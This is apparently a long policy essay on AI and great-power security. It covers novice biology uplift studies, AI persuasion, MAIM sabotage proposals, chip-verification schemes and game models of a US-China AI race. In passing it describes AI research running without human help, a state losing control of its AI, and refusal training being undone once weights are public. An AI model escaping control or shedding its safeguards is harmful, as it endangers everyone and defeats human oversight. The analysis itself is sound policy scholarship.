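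Recent experiments suggest that AI helps beginners much more with computer-based biology problems than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners who used AI models were about four times as accurate on such problems as those who did not. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the research group Active Site tested 153 beginners in a laboratory over eight weeks. About 5 percent of those with AI completed the main set of tasks, compared with 7 percent of those who had only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but the trial was too small to rule out chance.

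The laboratory result fits Fearon's point that producing and delivering a weapon at scale is a separate obstacle from learning how to make one. The result is only modestly reassuring, because the trial used models from mid-2025 and models from late 2026 are far more capable. The International AI Safety Report 2026 notes that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help beginners. Those safeguards offer little protection once a model's weights are public.

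Fearon's other worry is mass subversion, meaning propaganda that destroys people's trust in their government and in each other. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 British adults. Further training made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and a small open-weight model could match a much larger one, so a small group could afford such a tool. But the participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot, whereas a propagandist must first get people's attention. Fearon expects more suspicion and division, and thinks it fanciful that AGI would bring huge majorities round to one view.

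Small groups could also draw states into war. An attack by gunmen in Kashmir set off the fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025, although the public evidence linking the gunmen to the Pakistani government was thin. A similar group with a biological weapon could kill far more people and leave even less evidence of who had helped it. The victim's government would be under great pressure to retaliate, even if it was unsure who was responsible.

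### What calms states may arm groups

Fearon thinks the United States and China may have a common interest in keeping such capabilities from terrorists, as the United States and the Soviet Union came to have in nuclear nonproliferation. An epidemic could spread to both countries, whoever started it. The experiments on beginners give both governments a reason to act before the danger is proven, though perhaps not a strong enough reason to override commercial interests. The same biological knowledge is useful in medicine, and Fearon expects this dual-use problem to be far more severe than it was with nuclear technology. The two countries have a weaker common interest in limiting propaganda, because states use it against each other.

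Publishing a model's weights narrows the gap between states, which may reduce their fear of being dominated, but it also gives the model to every group that can afford to run it. Keeping the weights secret stops most groups from getting them, but prolongs the leader's monopoly if rivals cannot catch up by other means.

Governments can partly avoid this trade-off, because the lag between two states is separate from the delay before the public gets a model. If China matched an American model after three months and neither country published an equivalent for another 18 months, the two governments would be nearly level while small groups waited 21 months. Commey's model of withholding suggests this would still do some harm, since hospitals and other defenders would also have to wait unless they got early access. Other states would have to rely on two suppliers for their most capable AI, and those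 that refused would have a reason to steal the weights or build their own models.

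## Could threats, reassurance or agreements prevent an attack?

However AI spreads, there will probably be a period when one state is ahead and another fears what it will do with its lead. Governments could try to prevent an attack during that period by threatening each other, by making an attack look pointless or unnecessary, or by agreeing to slow down. These methods partly conflict. For example, a state that leaves its data centres open to sabotage may reassure its rival, but it also makes an attack easier.

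### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known proposal based on threats is mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that if one great power bids for a strategic monopoly through AI, any rival great power that sees this will sabotage the project before it succeeds. If each great power can sabotage the others' projects, none should dare to try. Under MAIM, the United States and China threaten each other, and Russia could join in.

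Under MAIM, states threaten to sabotage only some AI development. The activity most likely to provoke sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", which *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defines as fully autonomous AI research and development. A state that started one might turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming advantage. It might also lose control of the AI, which would endanger its allies as well as its rivals.

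A worried state would begin with spying. If it saw a dangerous project, it could covertly degrade the rival's training runs, then move on to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain this escalation ladder to each other in advance, so that minor sabotage is not mistaken for the start of a war. They also want states to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and to help rivals distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial ones.

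Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is named after mutual assured destruction but works differently. A nuclear state threatens to retaliate after an attack, and deterrence has failed if it ever has to carry out the threat. Under MAIM, a state attacks a rival's AI project before suffering any harm itself, and it may carry out small attacks fairly often. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the victim doesn't need to know who attacked, because the risk of losing the project is itself a deterrent. They see MAIM as a way to gain some years to set up something more stable.

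In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the political scientist Michael Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. He argues that nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM requires both sides to keep that ability.

Oscar Delaney of IAPS separates MAIM's forecast that states will sabotage each other's AI from its recommendation that governments make this arrangement more stable. Someone could accept the forecast and still want to prevent the sabotage. Delaney thinks the recommendation depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much slowing down would help make AI safe, and how one feels about a future that the United States and China share.

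### Could a state see the danger in time?

A state can only sabotage a dangerous project in time if it knows how far the project has come. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that either superpower could keep track. Chips and data centres are the easiest to count, but better algorithms may matter as much, which is why DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025. Progress may also come in bursts that end before analysts understand them, and spies would have to watch many laboratories at once. A spy who can monitor a rival's programme can usually steal from it too, so the rival has good reason to treat monitoring as hostile.

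A state could therefore miss a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless project. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is making such a bid. Intelligence agencies would detect 90 percent of real bids, but would also raise the alarm over 10 percent of harmless programmes. The probability that an alarm is correct is then

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.32.

About two thirds of alarms would be false, even though the agencies are right nine times out of ten. A government with the 22 percent threshold from the earlier bargaining example would attack after any alarm.

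Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is correct, but a government with sabotage plans ready and a policy of using them would probably act on a false alarm more often than one without. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that most projections put the time from the start of a recursion to superintelligence at months or years, which would leave time to act. This may be too optimistic. Even METR, working inside Anthropic with the company's help, could give only a wide range for how much Anthropic's progress had sped up, and spies would usually have less access.

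Arnold also describes how the fear of being attacked could cause an attack. If each side thinks the other will strike as soon as it detects a breakthrough, a state that has made one may want to strike first. Deception would make this worse, because a state trying to avoid sabotage has a strong reason to understate its progress, and its rival will know that.

### Would sabotage work?

Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier AI is easy to damage. Developers need billions of dollars' worth of chips, and the data centres that house them give off too much heat to be easily built underground. Most laboratories have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of new chips for months or years.

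Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller disagree. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The dispute is partly about what an attacker needs to destroy. Only a few companies train frontier models, so an attacker trying to delay the next model would have far fewer targets than one trying to cripple a whole industry. But it might have to attack repeatedly, as the United States and Israel did in Iran.

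The threat of sabotage may also fail to deter a state from seeking superintelligence, because the state loses the project whether it gives up or is sabotaged, and if it tries, it might succeed. Suppose success would be worth 100 to a state, the attempt costs 10, and its rivals have an 80 percent chance of stopping it. The attempt is then worth 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10, so the state goes ahead. To deter it, its rivals would need a more than 90 percent chance of stopping it.

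This objection is weaker if the victim of sabotage loses more than just the project. Superintelligence research would probably share data centres with ordinary commercial AI, so an attack on the research would also damage the commercial AI. If the state would lose 20 from that damage, the attempt is worth 10 − 0.8 × 20 = −6, and the threat works. However, the state could then move its research to separate sites, which would weaken the threat again.

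Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop every attempt. A state that expects sabotage has to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and it may choose slower and safer methods if its rivals object most strongly to a recursion. If it rejects talks and fortifies its data centres instead, its rivals will at least know what it intends. That last benefit is doubtful, because companies also fortify data centres against thieves and terrorists, and a rival could easily mistake ordinary caution for a bid for dominance.

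### Red lines and escalation

Unlike a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, an AI project has no clear point at which it becomes intolerable. Delaney warns that a state could exploit this by adding a little computing power at a time, so that no single step seemed worth fighting over. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the red line at intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their successors without human help. They say disruption would clearly be justified if a rival reached that point.

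That extreme case is clear, but the approach to it is gradual. The share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude has reportedly reached 26 percent. A Chinese government that considered 100 percent intolerable would have to decide whether to act at 50, 80 or 95 percent, and it would need to know the true figure. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, which would make recursion useless as a red line.

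Deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and Hendrycks and Khoja note that no rival has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. Delaney makes a similar point about Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Both examples support the general claim, but they involve acts that are easy to notice, such as a cyberattack that cuts off power. With AI, the line may be vague and the forbidden act may also be hidden.

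Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr fear that each side would watch the other's AI development with near paranoia, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also call the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja think that description better fits a state seeking total dominance than the state trying to stop it. They argue that gradual sabotage would give both sides time to negotiate before anyone used missiles.

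Small attacks could serve as a warning, but only if the victim knows who carried them out and why. If a training run fails for no obvious reason, the developer may blame a software fault, a criminal gang or the wrong country. A state that keeps its sabotage secret to avoid retaliation will therefore find it hard to use that sabotage to send a message.

Hendrycks and Khoja also compared MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They made the comparison before the wider war of 2026, which suggests that preventive attacks can be hard to contain. And Iran, unlike China, had no nuclear weapons.

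In the simplest version of Philip Root's game model, the United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whether or not the other cooperates. Root finds that adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or the option of a preemptive strike makes the competition even less stable.

### Protecting, punishing and reassuring

In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller examines what a state can do to avoid being attacked. Mueller groups the options into three approaches, which affect different parts of an attacker's decision.

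| Approach | What it changes for the attacker | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Protect and preempt | The attack is less likely to succeed | Expensive in advance, and the attacker can choose any weak point that remains |
| Threaten and respond | The attack costs more | Hard to believe for small attacks, and weak against secret ones |
| Reassure and reward | Not attacking looks better | Rivals may not trust the promises |

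Protection includes hiding targets, hardening them and having spare capacity, possibly in allied countries. It does not depend on anyone believing a threat or a promise. However, it slows AI development, and the companies that expect to gain most from being first will be the least willing to accept the delay. The "preempt" part, which means destroying the rival's ability to attack, could itself start the war.

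Punishment is cheaper for the United States because it already has the forces. But Mueller doubts that threatening an equal attack on the rival's AI would be enough. A country that is losing the race might willingly sacrifice its own programme to destroy a better one. The victim would have to threaten something worse, and the attacker might not believe that the victim would start a larger conflict over a few damaged servers. Precise threats are easier to believe, but an opponent can then do anything that falls just short of triggering them.

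Reassurance matters because a government compares attacking with what it expects to happen if it doesn't, as Japan's leaders did in 1941. To reassure China, the United States could share some AI technology with Chinese firms or be more open about its plans. Mueller warns that rivals will give more weight to actions than to words and will notice whatever confirms their suspicions. He thinks rewards work best when they are continuous and the recipient would lose them by misbehaving.

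A state cannot pursue all three approaches to the full. Sharing technology may calm a rival but also strengthen it, and building the means to punish an attack may look like preparing to launch one. Mueller therefore favours measures that help with one approach without harming the others. The clearest example is better tracing of covert attacks, which makes punishment more credible and threatens only those who attack. Spare computing capacity also does little to frighten a rival. He would have American officials avoid exaggerating AGI's military benefits, although AI companies will probably keep doing so because they need to attract investors.

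Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy relies mainly on protection. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as these change. The aim is to leave the country able to avoid disaster whoever reaches AGI first, rather than to win the race or slow it. This is useful because the government does not have to predict when AGI will arrive. But if the leader's AI could soon defeat any defence, the strategy would not protect a country that was behind.

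Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, adds reassurance. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. Each would also watch the other closely, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and prepare its whole society for attacks and accidents involving AI. Mazarr thinks superintelligence will come through many small steps and reach some fields long before others, so neither country will face a single moment when it must act or lose everything. He expects a series of smaller dangers instead, such as an engineered disease or an attack on a power grid, which bombing a rival's data centres would not prevent.

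Hendrycks and Khoja reject that premise. They think a recursion could let one side leap ahead quickly, in which case a promise not to interfere would protect the state making the leap. The evidence so far fits Mazarr's view slightly better, since even METR's estimate for Anthropic is a doubling of speed rather than a sudden break, but this evidence doesn't rule out a break later.

Two parts of Mazarr's proposal also conflict. The United States would hide and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure, while both countries would try to learn as much as possible about each other's programmes. If China also hid and dispersed its infrastructure, American intelligence would find it harder to monitor. Spare capacity at known sites would interfere less with monitoring than secret sites would, but it would also protect less well against missiles.

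### Can a leader promise restraint?

A rival might not need to attack if it trusted the leader not to abuse its power. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could credibly promise not to threaten other countries' survival, even if AI gave it the means. This is the commitment problem again, and they identify two reasons AI makes it especially hard.

One is the power-shift problem, in which a penalty that seems large to a country today may mean little once that country has become far stronger. The United States might care about its reputation now because it needs allies and trading partners, but it would need them much less if it gained a decisive strategic advantage.

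The type-shift problem is that intentions change. A sincere president may leave office, and leaders who stay may become more ambitious once domination is within reach. China would have to trust people who are not yet in power, in a situation that nobody has faced.

These problems rule out some of the usual ways of proving good intentions. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 10 to a peaceful American government, and that an aggressive one would gain the same 10 plus another 100 from dominating its rivals later. If the United States gave up something worth 8 to show goodwill, China would learn nothing about its intentions, because an aggressive government would have even more reason to make the same sacrifice. Taking on a continuing burden that the United States would have to bear whatever it did would fail for the same reason.

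It would be better to impose a cost only if a government breaks its promise. For example, the United States could place assets in escrow, held by someone outside its control, and lose them if it tried to subjugate another country. If subjugation were worth 100 to an aggressive government, the assets would have to be worth more than 100, or that government would sacrifice them. But if AI then made the American economy ten times larger, a deposit of 120 might matter no more than 12 does now. No such arrangement exists on anything like this scale.

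More ambitiously, the United States could try to make it impossible to use its AI to dominate other countries. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. Developers might write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave, and train the models to refuse requests that violate it. But training does not make refusals reliable, and anyone with the weights can cheaply undo it. A model that refused to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that led to them, or help to build a successor without the same limits. China would also need to know that the United States had no secret models, which is much harder to show than how a known model behaves.

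Patell and Guest point out that partial reassurance may be enough because a rival is unlikely to be certain of the worst, though they do not claim that any single measure would be convincing. In the earlier example, the rival made three estimates of 60 percent, the last being the chance that the United States would abuse its advantage. Together these gave a probability of about 22 percent, right at the threshold for an attack. If restraint lowered only the last estimate, to 40 percent, the combined probability would fall to about 14 percent. Regular diplomacy can help reassure a rival, even though promises are easy to make, because it provides up-to-date evidence about whether American aims are changing.

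### Two kinds of race

Reassurance concerns what the leader will do with its power, whereas an agreement to slow down would reduce the danger while both sides are still developing AI. Whether they would keep the agreement depends on what each would gain by cheating.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose to hold back or to race, which means putting speed ahead of safety. Exactly one country will reach AGI first and get a benefit A, while the other gets a smaller benefit B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first, but if only one races, the other's chance drops to x. When either country races, both lose c because of the added danger, which could include accidents, misuse or war.

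Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 20 percent. If both countries think racing adds little danger, so that c is 1, their expected payoffs are as follows, with the American payoff first.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 6, 6 | 2.6, 7.4 |
| **United States races** | 7.4, 2.6 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The United States does better by racing whether China holds back (7.4 against 6) or races (5 against 2.6), and the same is true of China. So both race and get 5 each, although they would each get 6 if both held back. Neither side would keep a promise to hold back, because each would gain by breaking it even if it were sure that the other would keep its word.

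Now suppose that both think racing is much more dangerous, so that c is 4.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 6, 6 | −0.4, 4.4 |
| **United States races** | 4.4, −0.4 | 2, 2 |

This is a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. The United States now prefers to hold back if China does, but it still prefers to race if China races, because China's racing would create the danger anyway. Both countries could race out of mistrust, even though neither wants to.

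The situation becomes a trust dilemma when c is larger than what a country gains by racing alone, before counting the danger. That gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B), or 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 in this example. A country should then hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will hold back is higher than this gain divided by c, which is 60 percent when c is 4 and 24 percent when c is 10.

Several disagreements described earlier are about these numbers. If James Fearon is right that AGI will not overcome nuclear deterrence, the winner's extra benefit is fairly small and the countries are more likely to be in a trust dilemma. The quick spread of AI also makes a trust dilemma more likely, because it raises what the country in second place gets. A belief that a small head start will decide everything makes one less likely.

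Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the race is a trust dilemma, and that people who expect superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage should also expect a race to be extremely dangerous. In the model, these expectations would raise both the prize and c. If both doubled, a country would still need to be 60 percent sure of its rival. Warnings about the power of AI therefore make an agreement easier only if they convince governments that the dangers have grown more than the prize.

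Both governments would also have to be convinced of the dangers of AI. Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries have the same beliefs. If the United States instead thought c was 4 and China thought it was 1, China would race whatever the United States did, and the United States, expecting this, would race too. Scientific work on the dangers could therefore help an agreement most if Chinese and American experts both trusted the results.

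The model also assumes that the danger is the same whether one country races or both do. If a second racer added enough danger, a country might prefer to hold back even when its rival raced. Each side would then have a reason to appear determined to race, hoping the other would give way, which is a different and perhaps more dangerous game.

### Why quick detection matters

Real governments could revisit their choice over time. In the second version of the model, the countries choose again in every round until one reaches AGI, and they earn some return from ordinary AI in the meantime. They can agree to hold back, but to race permanently if either cheats. Abraham and colleagues find that such an agreement can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma, provided AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and both countries earn more by holding back together than by racing together.

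The length of a round depends on how quickly each side can discover cheating. Take the first table, where c is 1, and suppose AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving each year. Each country earns 0.5 a year from ordinary AI if both hold back, 0.3 if both race, and 0.8 if it races alone. If cheating takes a year to discover, the condition for cooperation fails, because the cheater has an even chance of finishing the race before its rival reacts. If discovery takes a month, the chance of AGI arriving first is only about 6 percent, and the agreement holds.

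These numbers are invented, and the model assumes that a country can start racing again as soon as it discovers the cheating. A country that had let its research team break up might be unable to restart. Root also finds that repeated rounds make the competition worse, so repetition does not always help. But the example explains why verification could sustain an agreement between countries that would otherwise cheat.

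### What inspectors could check

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's dead-zone argument suggests that inspectors would struggle to check compliance with a ban on military AI without seeing too many secrets. Miles Brundage, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, is more hopeful about limits on the largest AI projects, because they need so much computing power. He would not try to monitor the many smaller AI systems.

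Inspectors need to know where the chips are, who is using them and for what. Brundage suggests that countries account for how they have used most of their chips, much as a company accounts for its money. A chip can do only a limited number of calculations a second, so if a country can show what a data centre's chips were doing all month, they cannot also have trained a secret model. Special hardware might confirm the country's account without revealing the model, but engineers still have to develop much of the technology.

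That leaves "dark compute", or chips whose use nobody has explained. A country would have to account for nearly all of its chips. If China has 2.7 million H100-equivalents and accounts for 95 percent of them, the other 135,000 could be enough to train a frontier model. If the United States has five times as many chips, it would have to account for 99 percent to leave the same number unexplained. The country with more chips therefore has to open more of its industry to inspection to give its rival the same confidence.

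An agreement to limit chips becomes harder to verify over time. Suppose unexplained chips amount to a tenth of what a dangerous project would need. If the total number of chips doubles every nine months and countries account for the same share of them, the number of unexplained chips also doubles every nine months. If better methods also halve the number of chips needed every year, there would be enough unexplained chips for a dangerous project in about 17 months. If the agreement also froze the total number of chips, this would take about 40 months. Better inspections could extend that time, but an agreement that only set a fixed limit on chips would soon become useless.

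In Li Gan's catch-up model, if the United States paused with a six-month lead and China did not, China would draw level in about a year. That might reassure China, but few American governments would accept it. If both paused, the lead would remain, and China would have to trust the United States not to use it.

An agreement also needs a penalty for cheating. Brundage would make access to advanced chips depend on compliance, and might build in a way to switch the chips off remotely. Other penalties could include tariffs and, in extreme cases, military action by compliant countries. This resembles MAIM, but in his view countries would use force in response to the violation of a clear standard rather than because one government was afraid. Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM could lead to such an agreement, because rivals may accept inspections only once they can disrupt each other's projects. But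 states could also use that ability to avoid inspections, by threatening sabotage whenever talks went badly.

### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have made a small start on agreements about AI. Their officials met in Geneva to discuss it in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was easy to make, since neither side wanted to hand over that decision, and neither can check whether the other is keeping it.

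The channel that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping told their officials to set up in May 2026 could be expanded. The two leaders met again in Washington in September, but the competition has continued, and in November the American government tightened its rules on Chinese access to chips. A limit on frontier AI would require far more trust and much better means of inspection than the two countries now have.

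Brundage suggests starting where the two rivals' interests overlap. Both want to keep dangerous models from terrorists, and neither wants the other to lose control of its AI. They might even agree on a minimum level of security for the most capable projects, although each would have to give up some opportunities to spy on the other. There is reason for caution, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly violated it on a large scale.

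Some useful steps would not require inspectors. The two governments could notify each other before a company releases a major model, arrange visits between research laboratories, or set up a direct line for asking whether a failure in a data centre was sabotage. These steps would not stop a government that had decided to attack, but they might prevent an attack based on a misunderstanding. Washington and Moscow set up their nuclear hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis showed how badly they needed one.
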